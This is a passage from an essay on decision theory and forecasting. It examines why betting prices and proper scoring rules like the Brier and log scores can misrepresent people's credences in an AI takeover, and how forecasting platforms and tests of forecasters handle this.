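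If utility may depend on the state, betting preferences determine only which events have probability zero, not how probable the other events are. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a more general theory, where comparisons made within each state identify neither the probability nor the utility. Even the zero probabilities are certain only if the person cares at least a little about money in every state.

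Decision theorists have long known about this difficulty. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory of expected utility is still the standard one, discussed it in letters with the game theorist Robert Aumann. Savage called the problem "serious, but I am willing to live with it" (Tsakas, 2023, *Belief identification by proxy*). His theory selects the one description in which money has the same value in every state, and its users have generally treated the probabilities in that description as the person's beliefs.

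### The price of a ticket on a catastrophe

This simplification is often harmless for ordinary events, because a dollar is worth about the same to most people whether or not it rains on Tuesday. But a dollar may be worth far less after AI has taken control of the world, and the effect on the price of a bet is easy to work out.

Let *p* be Ruth's credence in a takeover. Let *q* be her fair price for a small ticket, as a fraction of what the ticket pays, leaving aside how long her money is locked up. Let *A* be the value to her of an extra dollar if a takeover occurs, and *B* its value if none does. For each dollar that the ticket pays, she gains 1 − *q* dollars in a takeover and loses *q* dollars otherwise. She is indifferent when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

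p × (1 − q) × A = (1 − p) × q × B

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) × *B* gives

q / (1 − q) = [p / (1 − p)] × (A / B)

So she will bet at odds equal to her real odds multiplied by the relative value of a dollar. When *A* equals *B*, the price equals her credence. If her credence is 20%, her real odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. If a dollar is worth a tenth as much after a takeover, her betting odds are 0.025 and the price is about 2.4%.

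| Value of a dollar after a takeover, compared with its value otherwise | Fair price of a $100 ticket for someone whose credence is 20% |
|---|---|
| the same | $20.00 |
| a half | $11.11 |
| a tenth | $2.44 |
| 1/250 | $0.10 |
| nothing | $0 |

Daniel would name a price of ten cents if he gave a takeover a 0.1% chance and expected money to keep its value. A market maker who dealt with both of them could not tell from their prices which was the sceptic.

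Ruth might even take Daniel's side of the bet. If a dollar would be worth a tenth as much to her after a takeover, she would refuse to buy the ticket at $5 and would gladly sell it at that price, although she thinks a takeover has a 20% chance. If money would be worthless after a takeover, she would pay nothing for the ticket, whatever *p* is. Daniel's willingness to sell doesn't reveal his belief either. He keeps the money from the sale if there is no takeover and pays out worthless dollars if there is one, so he should be willing to sell at any price above zero, whether he thinks the chance is 0.1% or 90%.

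The value of a dollar won in a bet depends on the event. After human extinction, nobody would be left to spend it. If AI took control but left people alive, money might still have some use. Transformative AI that remained under human control could raise or lower the price people would pay for a bet on it, since someone it made rich would have little need for another dollar, while someone who lost a career to it would need the money badly.

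Economists call *q* a risk-neutral probability. Nau and McCardle (1991) describe such probabilities as products of probabilities and the marginal value of money. In *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities*, Nau (1995) found that small monetary gambles reveal probabilities only in this distorted form. He also showed that the distorted numbers are still enough to work out the person's best decision. Ruth can therefore plan her affairs with 2.4%, but the figure would mislead Daniel, who wants to know how likely she thinks a takeover is.

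Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives a commercial example of the same difference. An investor deciding how to invest asks a property expert about future house prices. The investor does not care whether the expert will buy a house, so a number that only predicts the expert's purchases is not enough.

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs*, describes an expert whose bets would mislead an observer about her beliefs. A foreigner consults a local specialist about who will win an election in a remote country. She expects a certain candidate to win, but she thinks he would be such a disaster for her country that no payment would matter to her if he did. She will therefore put no money on him, and the foreigner will conclude that he has no chance.

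Baccelli also develops the case that Aumann put to Savage, in which a Mr Smith's wife must have an operation that will either cure or kill her. Suppose Mr Smith is a surgeon and thinks each result equally likely. If her death would halve his enjoyment of money, he will pay up to 33 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if she dies. If it would leave him indifferent to money, he will pay nothing for the ticket. In both versions his choices satisfy all of Savage's conditions for rational preference, so an observer cannot tell from them that he thinks her death 50% likely.

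A third version does give an observer reason to suspect that something besides belief affects Mr Smith's choices. Suppose that without his wife he would become cautious, so that his enjoyment of a sum would grow with its square root rather than in proportion to it. He can choose a ticket on the operation failing, which he thinks has a 50% chance, or a ticket on an event that can happen only if she lives, which he thinks has a 10% chance. With a prize of $100, the failure ticket is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to him and the other is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he takes the 10% ticket. With a prize of $9, the failure ticket is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the other is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so he takes the failure ticket. If the observer infers his beliefs from these choices, the event he seems to think likelier changes with the size of the prize.

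### Hedges, stakes and influence

A person's other assets can also affect the price. Soon after Alex Tabarrok called a bet a tax on bullshit, the economist and blogger Noah Smith objected that Tabarrok had committed the "Fundamental Error of Risk". The passage quoted in *[LINK] Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* explains that the error is to look at assets one at a time, when the risk of an asset, including a bet, depends mainly on how it relates to everything else the person holds.

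Tabarrok recounts on Marginal Revolution how Smith used two bets as a demonstration. The person on the other side of each bet thought Smith an idiot for accepting, but he had arranged the pair so that he could not lose. For instance, he might have paid one person $30 for a ticket worth $100 if some event happened, and the other $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it didn't. He would then have spent $90 to receive $100 for certain, and neither bet would have shown how likely he thought the event was.

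Tabarrok accepted that bets reveal beliefs "usually but not necessarily", and argued that Smith's trick is rarely possible because most personal bets create an asset that exists nowhere else. For example, he had once bet Bryan Caplan on how an expert would answer a particular question, and no market sells protection against that. Caplan replied on Econlib that if portfolios reveal beliefs, Smith and Tyler Cowen should be able to tell from a random person's portfolio what he believes. He thought ordinary people consider a bet on its own, without weighing it against their pensions.

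That may be true of a $50 wager on unemployment figures. But a single bet can hedge a risk the bettor already has. The blogger Eli Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, reports general agreement with Cowen that a large part of anyone's portfolio consists of things nobody trades. Ruth's job, health and life are exposed to what AI does. Suppose a programmer gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by some year and expects it to end her career, making a dollar worth three times as much to her. By the formula, her odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so she will pay up to $43 for a ticket that pays $100 if it arrives. She is buying insurance, and an observer who took the price as her credence would arrive at more than double the true figure.

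People can hedge disappointment in the same way. A commenter on the page that quotes Smith mentions Stephen Hawking, who had spent years studying black holes and bet that they did not exist. The winnings would be some comfort if he lost his subject, and he would be too pleased to mind losing the bet if black holes did exist. The bet is therefore at least as much evidence of what Hawking hoped for as of what he expected.

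When stakes are large, betting prices also depend on risk aversion, the preference for a certain sum over a gamble with the same average payoff. Suppose Ruth has $10,000, that each doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her (a common assumption in economics), and that a takeover would not change the value of money. She will pay about $19.92 for a ticket that pays $100, very close to the $20 that her credence implies. For a ticket that pays $10,000, however, she will pay no more than about $1,430, and she would want about $3,250 to sell one. Someone who ignored her risk aversion could infer a credence of 14% from her buying price and 32% from her selling price. In *Subjective Bayesian Beliefs*, Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues (2013) repeated a classic laboratory experiment on how people revise their beliefs given new data, with careful controls for risk aversion. The controls significantly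 changed the conclusions about how far people depart from the correct calculation.

Small stakes avoid that distortion but introduce another. Cowen, on Marginal Revolution, compared small personal bets to loyalty to a sports team. A bettor can decide that a modest wager will barely affect his finances and make it for the pleasure of taking a side, much as Cowen enjoys cheering for the basketball player Tony Parker without betting on him. To learn what people really think, Cowen would look at whom they marry, how much they spend and how they use their time. These choices involve serious stakes, though an observer can infer little from a marriage about anyone's credence in an AI takeover. Ruth, too, might accept an expected loss of $15 from exaggerating 5% to 20% in order to look bold in public.

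Accepting a bet is also less reliable evidence of belief when the bettor can affect the event. Baccelli gives the example of an archer who would win $100 by missing a target. He may accept the bet and then miss on purpose, so his acceptance does not show how good a shot he thinks he is. Economists call this moral hazard. Ruth has little influence over whether AI takes control of the world, but the staff of an AI company have some influence over when they release a powerful system, so an engineer's bet on a release date may reflect a plan to release the system then.

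### Getting from the price back to the belief

Savage answered the operation case by redescribing the prizes. On his description, Mr Smith receives either "$50 and the operation has failed" or "$50 and the operation has succeeded", and these are different prizes. Baccelli replies that Savage's method would then require asking Mr Smith about impossible offers, such as one that gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails.

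Baccelli prefers a solution from the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, who added imaginary choices to real ones. An observer would ask Ruth to suppose that the chance of a takeover is one half, and to compare getting an extra $100 only if there is no takeover with getting an extra $1,000 only if there is one. If she is indifferent, a dollar is worth a tenth as much to her after a takeover. The observer, knowing that she will pay $2.44 for the real ticket, can then reverse the formula, dividing her betting odds of 0.025 by 0.1 to get real odds of 0.25 and a credence of 20%.

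Baccelli acknowledges a drawback of this solution. Nobody can put Ruth in a world where a takeover has a 50% chance and watch what she does. The full method also requires her to compare prospects with different stipulated chances of a takeover, a choice that no one with a single set of beliefs ever faces. So the observer has to rely on what Ruth says she would prefer. Daniel asked for a bet because he did not want to take Ruth's word for her credence, but he can interpret the bet only by taking her word for these preferences. Her word may still be more reliable here, because she has less reason to exaggerate how much she would care about money after a takeover than to exaggerate how likely one is.

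Tsakas tries to avoid hypothetical choices by finding a related question on which the person has nothing at stake. In his main example, a man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, and an observer wants to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover. She will pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovering. If money is worth three times as much to her when he is well and they can enjoy it together, she thinks the chance is 75%, and if it is worth nine times as much, 50%.

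Now suppose he has joined a trial of a promising drug, with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. His wife cares a great deal whether he recovers, but once that is known she does not care which pill he took. The observer can therefore offer her one set of bets on the pill that count only if he recovers, and another set that count only if he does not. Within each set, money is worth the same to her whether she wins or loses, so her prices are her credences. Suppose her credence that he took the placebo is 25% if he recovers and about 56% if he does not. Only one pair of recovery rates fits both credences, 10% with the placebo and 30% with the drug. If the placebo does nothing, her credence in his recovery without the trial is 10%.

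The method also works without a drug trial. Tsakas suggests telling the wife that a doctor has predicted recovery, and that there is an even chance that the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are pure noise. An observer could do the same with Ruth, using a report that predicts a takeover, and offer her bets on whether its author is an expert or a fraud. The bets would still work if a dollar were worth a tenth as much after a takeover, because both sides of each bet would lose value equally. The observer would have to assume that Ruth doesn't care whether the author is competent once she knows whether the takeover happened, which is much easier to believe than that she doesn't care about the takeover.

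Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and Zank (2025), in *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs through Betting Consistency*, propose a test that uses the bets themselves. An analyst uses bets on one event to find the sum halfway in value between two others, then checks that bets on a different event give the same answer. The cautious Mr Smith would fail, because the sum halfway in value between nothing and $100 is $50 for him if his wife lives and $25 if she dies. But someone who would simply enjoy money half as much after a spouse's death would pass, since halving every value doesn't change the midpoint. Ruth would also pass if her dollars were worth a tenth as much after a takeover, and her price would still be $2.44.

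An analyst can trade credence against value because, under expected utility, each state adds its own separate term to the sum. Some rival theories of choice lack that structure. Baccelli (2019) argues that they are less exposed to the problem, and that choices alone can sometimes identify a person's beliefs even when the person has no influence over the event, though earlier writers had thought such influence necessary. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) presents a model in which the pain of a loss depends on the gain the person stood to make, so an analyst can no longer rescale each state by itself. Identification then holds within the class of models the paper allows, so an observer would first need some reason to think that Ruth's preferences belong to that class.

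None of these methods recovers her credence if money is worthless to her after a takeover. The imaginary choices would at least show why her price is zero, because she would say that $1,000 in such a world is no better than nothing. Daniel would then know that her price doesn't imply she thinks a takeover is impossible. But he would not know whether her credence was 0.1%, 20% or 90%, since all three lead to the same choices. Bets on the author of the report would not help either, because she would not care about winning any bet that paid out only after a takeover. Scoring rules, which reward forecasters once the outcome is known, have the same weakness when the reward is money. The payment has to reach her while she can still use it, so people who want to bet on doom sometimes arrange for the sceptic to pay first.

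## What a score rewards, and how little one outcome tells

A scoring rule replaces the opponent in a bet with a formula. Ruth reports a probability, and the formula sets her reward based on that probability and whether the event happens. *Incentivizing Truthful Forecasting with Proper Scoring Rules* (Roth, 2024) presents such formulas as a way to get an expert's honest belief about an event that we will observe only once, which seems to suit an AI takeover exactly. The scoring rule has to be proper, meaning that forecasters maximize their expected reward by reporting their true credence.

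### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The most obvious formula, which scores a forecaster by the probability she gave to whatever happened, fails this test. Suppose Ruth believes a takeover has a 20% chance. If she reports 20%, her expected score is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. If she reports 0%, it is 0.8, so the rule rewards her for claiming a certainty she doesn't have. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) applies the same rule to a weather forecaster who thinks sunshine is 70% likely and does best to announce 100%.

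Meteorologists found better rules in the 1950s. The Brier score is a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let *p* be Ruth's credence and *r* the number she reports. Her expected penalty is

p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r² = (r − p)² + p × (1 − p)

Ruth's report doesn't affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *r* equals *p*. She therefore minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her actual credence, so the Brier score is proper. With a credence of 20%, she expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 20% and 0.1825 for reporting 5%.

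The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. It is also proper, because p × ln(r) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − r) is highest where p / r = (1 − p) / (1 − r), which again gives *r* = *p*. The two scores differ most when someone is nearly certain and wrong.

| | Brier penalty, no takeover | Brier penalty, takeover | Log score, no takeover | Log score, takeover |
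|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel (0.1%) | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |
| Ruth (20%) | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |

A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, which no later success can offset, whereas the worst possible Brier penalty is 1.

In the proof, *p* is whatever Ruth believes, regardless of her evidence. The neighbour who gives 90% to a house sale because the house is number 8 expects his best score from reporting 90%. By his own estimate, reporting a more sensible 15% would add 0.56 to his penalty. Ruth and Daniel were already reporting their beliefs sincerely, which is what a proper rule gives people a reason to do, and each expects to win. She expects a Brier penalty of 0.16 for herself and 0.20 for him, while he expects 0.001 for himself and 0.04 for her.

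A score can also reward people for finding things out, but only up to a point. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, imagine an expert who must predict whether a biased coin will land heads tomorrow, and who may flip it today as often as she likes at a fixed cost per flip. Every proper rule gives her a reason to report her estimate honestly, but some rules encourage her more strongly to refine it. Suppose she initially thinks every degree of bias is equally likely, and earns $100 minus $100 times her Brier penalty. The first flip raises her expected earnings by $2.78 and the hundredth by less than a fifth of a cent. If a flip costs ten cents and she has to choose the number in advance, she buys eleven. If it costs $3, she buys none and honestly reports 50%. Someone forecasting an AI takeover has no such repeatable trial to learn from, and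 would not be paid for careful thought until 2101.

### What an honest score takes for granted

The proof weights the two outcomes by Ruth's credence and by nothing else. That works only if the reward arrives, and matters equally to her, whichever way the question settles. Suppose it matters *w* times as much after a takeover as it would otherwise. Then the report that minimises her expected penalty satisfies

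r / (1 − r) = w × p / (1 − p)

This is the formula that gave her price for a ticket, with *w* replacing the relative value of a dollar. A credence of 20% again leads her to report 2.4% if a reward is worth a tenth as much after a takeover, and 0% if nobody would be around to pay her. The log score gives the same answers.

Someone also has to decide the correct answer. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), written for a forecasting site run by the research organisation RAND, gave RAND's team sole discretion over this. That is a formality when the question is about an election, but if it were whether AI had taken control of the world, Ruth would have to forecast the judges' decision as well as the event, and assume that they could still rule freely.

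Delay can distort a forecast even when everyone survives. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) quotes a top forecaster on CSET-Foretell, a site that the Georgetown centre ran, about whether the American government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. He said that a "yes" would earn him a lot of points, whereas a "no" would probably take five years to arrive, by which time he wouldn't care, so his *w* in the formula was well above 1.

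Sempere and Lawsen found the same distortion in the scoring rules of some forecasting sites. CSET-Foretell and Good Judgment Open averaged a forecaster's daily Brier penalties over the days a question was open. If a question asks whether something will happen within a year and it happens in the first few days, the question closes and those days determine the whole score. They would have counted for little if the question had stayed open all year.

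In Sempere and Lawsen's example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves "no" at the end of the year. The first two weeks make up all of the score if the event happens and 2/52 of it if not, so *w* is 26. The formula turns odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 26 to 9, so the best report for those two weeks is 74%. The expected penalty is 0.026 for reporting 74% and 0.081 for reporting the honest 10%. For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, they give a best report of 99.86%, but they entered the 1% as 1. Entering it as 0.01 gives 88%, which is still far above the honest 1%.

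Fixing the weight of each day in advance removes the flaw. Metaculus already did this when Sempere and Lawsen wrote. Its *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. If someone lands in 2027, the remaining days count as zeros in the average, which puzzles users who were right but receive a small score. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it knew of the flaw and had reported it during the original tournament, where other participants voted against a correction. It also said that its in-house platform for superforecasters uses a proper rule. CSET-Foretell moved to the University of Maryland and then to RAND. The site's 2024 guidance still describes Brier scores measured against the crowd and mentions no adjustment for questions that end early. RAND has since closed the site and keeps it as a read-only archive, so the flaw may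 never have been fixed there.

A proper scoring formula can stop rewarding honesty when the best score wins a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters competing for a prize, one who thinks an event has an 80% chance and one who thinks it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition that picks its winner without using chance can always make honesty the strictly best policy. Forecasters do act on such incentives. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results said he had modelled his competitors' entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most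 likely to win a prize. Witkowski and colleagues recommend a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of the prize.

Since March 2024, a forecaster's share of the prize money in Metaculus tournaments has been proportional to the square of their total score. The score on each question is the gap between their log score and everyone else's. Metaculus calls this "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. With too few, squaring gives forecasters a reason to gamble. An even chance of a total of 0 or 20 has the same average as a certain 10, but its average square is 200 instead of 100. Over many questions, luck evens out and there is little to gain by gambling.

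People also choose which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier penalty, and whose average so far is 0.09, should skip every question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. On a site that rewarded low averages, Ruth would skip the takeover question because she expects a penalty of 0.16, while Daniel, who expects 0.001, would gladly answer it. The site's average forecast would then move towards the sceptics' view, even if everyone who answered reported honestly.

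Some scoring rules reward forecasters for taking part, even when their forecasts are bad. Metaculus used to award points by a proper formula, but Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that on many questions it gave points even to someone who turned out to be maximally wrong. Lawsen and Sempere, one of whom ranked in the site's top 50, thought a new user could reach the top 100 within months by copying the crowd's median on every question. Metaculus dropped those points as its main score in late 2023. It now hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions so forecasters can't copy it.

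Forecasters can also score well without much insight by waiting, since most questions get easier as news comes in. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, point out that the Brier score commonly used in tournament research counts only from a person's first forecast, which gives latecomers an advantage. They propose proper rules that allow for timing and give later errors more weight. On data from a four-year tournament, the new rules led to different conclusions about which forecasters had the most foresight, so a good score depends partly on which proper rule the organisers chose.

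Finally, Ruth may want something other than points, such as to frighten a government into acting or to look bold. Quadratic penalties do little to stop her, because small exaggerations cost almost nothing. Under the payment of $100 minus $100 times the penalty, stating 20% when she sincerely believes 5% costs her an expected $2.25, whereas buying Daniel's ticket at $20 would lose her an expected $15. Moving from 0.1% to 1% costs Daniel less than a cent.

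Some sites would not have let him enter his exact probability. The platforms that Sempere and Lawsen examined for the early-closing flaw accepted only whole percentages, so he would have had to enter 0% or 1%. Metaculus accepts nothing below 0.1%, so someone who thinks the chance is one in a million has to overstate it a thousandfold.

### The evidence in a single outcome

Suppose all these conditions hold and the century ends without a catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the sceptics' final median was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%. The likelihood ratio is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability another gave to it. For a century without catastrophe, it is

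(1 − 0.0012) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.9988 / 0.80 ≈ 1.25

An observer who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would end up about 56% confident in the sceptics' forecast. A single head from a coin that may have two heads is stronger evidence, since a double-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair one to land heads. In a larger tournament in 2022, the median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Survival would be even weaker evidence here, because it is only about 1.03 times (0.9962 / 0.97) as likely under the superforecasters' forecast as under the experts'. It would move an undecided observer from 50% to 50.7% in favour of the superforecasters.

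A catastrophe would be powerful evidence for the worried group of 2023, favouring it by 0.20 / 0.0012, or 167 to 1. But if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to calculate the ratio. Whenever someone can check the result of an extinction question, the forecasters who gave the lower probability will have scored better, even if humanity only narrowly escaped.

The gap between two people's log scores on a question is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. If there is no takeover, Daniel scores −0.001 and Ruth scores −0.223, a gap of 0.222, which is about ln(1.25).

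If Ruth gave probability *p* to what happened, a rival can have given it at most 1, so the ratio of the rival's probability to hers can't exceed 1/*p*. She gives 80% to a century without a takeover, so if none happens, the ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. Daniel, who gives a takeover 0.1%, would get almost all of that. Someone who thought a takeover strictly impossible would beat Ruth by a factor of 1.25 and Daniel by a factor of 1.001. A century without a takeover would therefore be almost no help in deciding between 0.1% and one in a billion, though a policymaker might care a great deal about the difference. If a takeover happens, a rival could beat Daniel by a factor of up to 1,000, so his forecast faces a severe test, but it can fail that test only in a world that AI controls.

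Breaking the century into shorter periods doesn't increase the total evidence that a century without a takeover can provide. When Ruth made her prices consistent, she gave 9% to a takeover by 2050 and 11% to one between 2051 and 2100. Daniel gave 0.04% and 0.06%. If 2050 passes without a takeover, the ratio in his favour is 0.9996 / 0.91, or about 1.10. If the second half-century also passes without one, the ratio for that period is about 1.14. The product is 1.25, the same as for the whole century. Yearly questions would give about 75 ratios, each close to 1, with the same product. Some of the evidence would be available sooner, and the early ratios would be larger if Ruth expected the danger to come soon. If no takeover has happened by 2031, someone who gave 50% to a takeover by 2030 will face a ratio of up to 2.

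We get only one such outcome this century, but the small ratios would compound over many similar questions. If two people gave probabilities of 0.12% and 20% to each of a series of independent events and none happened, fourteen events would be enough to favor the first person by more than 20 to 1. With probabilities of 0.38% and 3%, it would take 113 events.

A single score also favours whoever took the more extreme position on the correct side. In an example from Metaculus, a forecaster believes a question has an 80% chance of a "yes". If she reports 80%, she gains 68 points for a "yes" and loses 132 for a "no". If she reports 99%, she gains 99 or loses 564. Her expected score is +28 for the honest report and −34 for the extreme one, but the extreme report scores higher four times in five. Metaculus concludes that scores on individual questions are "not very informative".

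### Catching someone who overstates small risks

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that even an enormous record of forecasts would not reveal the error that worries them most, a systematic tendency to overestimate very small risks. They call this tendency "empirically undetectable". They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does the same except that he never goes below 1%, so he reports 1% for an event whose chance is one in a million. They find that F would need to answer about a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of the better average score with the log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

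Their calculation compares the gap between F and G with the amount of luck in the scores. The gap is tiny because F and G differ only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is below 1%, and even there G's mistake adds little to his expected penalty. By the formula for the Brier score, reporting 1% when the true probability is *p* adds (0.01 − *p*)² to it, which averages about 0.0000003 over all questions. The superforecasters' overall Brier score, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* gives as 0.086, is about 250,000 times larger. With the log score, the gap is 0.000025.

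The rest depends on how much luck blurs the comparison. Let *D* be the average gap per question, and *V* the variance of the difference between F's score and G's score on a question, a measure of how widely it scatters. The number of questions needed for a 95% chance that F comes out ahead is approximately

N = 2.7 × V / D²

where 2.7 is the square of 1.645, the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a bell curve. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G answer different sets of questions. Then *V* includes all the luck of both forecasters, for instance whether F's elections happened to produce more upsets than G's. They put the variance at about 0.1 and drop the constants, which leaves 1/0.01⁴ for the log score and 1/0.01⁶ for the Brier score. If the constants stay in, the log figure rises to about two billion and the Brier figure to about two trillion. On their assumption,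 the problem is even worse than they say.

But F and G can answer the same questions, as people on forecasting sites routinely do. They then report identical numbers on 99% of the questions and get identical scores there, whatever happens, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the difference between their scores. All the scatter comes from events with a true chance below 1%, and with the log score both *V* and *D* are about 0.000025. The formula gives 2.7 / 0.000025, or roughly 110,000 questions. The Brier score needs about 80,000, because its gap is smaller but so is its scatter.

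F and G agree on most of those questions, so the answers don't help tell them apart. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, the numbers fall by another factor of a hundred.

| F and G answer | Questions needed, log score | Questions needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| different questions, as Narayanan and Kapoor calculate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| different questions, with the constants kept | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
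| the same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| the same questions, all on events below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The last row is a little optimistic, because only five or six of 1,100 such events would happen, and a bell curve describes such small counts poorly. A more exact calculation for the log score gives about 1,400.

Larger errors are easier to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records could not show whom to trust about small risks when one forecaster puts the risk from AI at 1% and another puts it at one in a million. Suppose these two gave the same probabilities, 1% and one in a million, to each of 300 ordinary events, and none happened. Each event would contribute a likelihood ratio of 0.999999 / 0.99, about 1.01, and together they would favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1.

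A thousand questions is a lot by the standards of past tournaments. Schuler and colleagues had 498 from four years of geopolitical forecasting, and RAND's archive has 298 scored questions from seven seasons. Few of those can have concerned events with a probability below 1%, because organisers prefer questions whose answers are in doubt. But someone could collect a thousand questions about rare events, such as whether a magnitude-7 earthquake will strike a particular country in the next month, whether a particular head of government will die in office before the end of the quarter, or whether a particular bank will fail. Such questions can be settled quickly and easily, and language models can already write and settle well over a thousand forecasting questions in a batch. The events would need to be fairly independent, since a pandemic or a financial crash could cause many of them at once.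 The site would also have to accept forecasts far below 1%. If it took only whole percentages, everyone would have to forecast as G does, except those who risked 0%.

So the error is detectable for ordinary rare events, and it would be useful to know which forecasters make it. Narayanan and Kapoor have a second argument that the arithmetic doesn't answer. They imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The record gives nobody a reason to believe it. Similarly, a thousand questions on earthquakes and bank failures would show whether Daniel can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk when there are past cases to count. But his 0.1% for an AI takeover rests on his decision to class AI with a thousand harmless inventions, and the questions would not test that decision. Nor could anyone assemble a thousand separate questions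 on AI takeover itself, because they would all be about the same event and settle together.

We would learn something about the forecaster from a poor result, but it would not explain much of the disagreement over AI. Someone who never gives a probability below 1% might say 1% when the evidence supports one in a million. That habit could not lead anyone to say 3%, let alone 20%. If Ruth is wrong, the mistake is in her reasons for thinking AI dangerous, and she could make it even with a flawless record on earthquakes.

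Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the scoring pushes forecasts upwards. The log score punishes a confident mistake far more than it rewards a confident success, so they think a forecaster with only a rough range in mind should report its higher end. By Metaculus's figures, moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong. But a forecaster who believes the probability is 99.9% expects to be wrong only once in a thousand times, so on average she gains 0.0067 by reporting 99.9% instead of 99%. The severe penalty keeps the rule proper and gives her no reason to retreat to 99%. She might still retreat if she dreaded a ruinous score more than she valued a good average, but the proof that the rule is proper assumes she is aiming for the best average.

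They make a better point in a footnote. A proper scoring rule rewards people for reporting the average of their range, whereas what we ordinarily mean by a belief may be closer to the median. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the chance of a takeover is 1 in 10,000 and 10% confident that it is 10%. The median is 1 in 10,000, but the average is 1.01%. The average is also the right credence by Lewis's rule for averaging over possible chances. Almost all of it comes from the higher estimate, so two people who agree on everything else will report very different numbers if one gives that estimate 10% and the other 1%. If the century passes without a takeover, the likelihood ratio between their forecasts will be only about 1.01.

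## Whether any test can tell an informed forecaster from an ignorant one

A proper score can rank two forecasters, but it can't show whether either knows anything. A weather forecaster with an average Brier penalty of 0.25 may know nothing and say 50% every day, or she may know everything about a place where rain is as random as a coin toss. To tell which, we would have to know in advance how predictable the weather is. For this reason, Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, recommend scoring rules for comparing forecasters but not for validating a single forecaster.

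Economists and statisticians have asked whether a pass-or-fail test could do better. They usually call the tester Alice and the forecaster Bob, and assume that events have true probabilities, much like Popper's propensities. Bob either knows those probabilities or knows nothing except how Alice will test him. Alice wants to catch an ignorant Bob without failing an informed one, so suppose she accepts only tests that meet a 5% condition, meaning that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities, whatever they are, fails at most 5% of the time.

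### A single yes-or-no event

Suppose Alice wants a test that fails an informed forecaster at most 5% of the time, and she has only one question, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. Bob says 50%. If her rule fails him when it rains, it would also fail an informed forecaster who said 50% because that was the true chance, and that forecaster would fail half the time. A rule that fails Bob when it stays dry has the same problem. Anyone who says 50% must therefore pass whether or not it rains, and the same argument applies to every forecast between 5% and 95%. Alice can fail someone who said 3% if it rains, because an informed forecaster who said 3% would fail this way only 3% of the time.

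Ruth's 20% forecast of an AI takeover passes any test that meets the condition, whether or not a takeover happens. Daniel's 0.1% can fail one only if a takeover happens. Someone who has never heard of AI can also pass by saying 50%.

A longer record gives Alice more ways to fail Bob. If he says 50% for each of ten unrelated events, all 1,024 possible sequences of results are equally likely on his forecast. She may fail him on up to 51 of them, for instance on the 22 in which at most one event happens or at least nine do. An ignorant Bob can no longer rely on repeating 50% to pass, so he needs a better method.

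### How to pass without knowing anything

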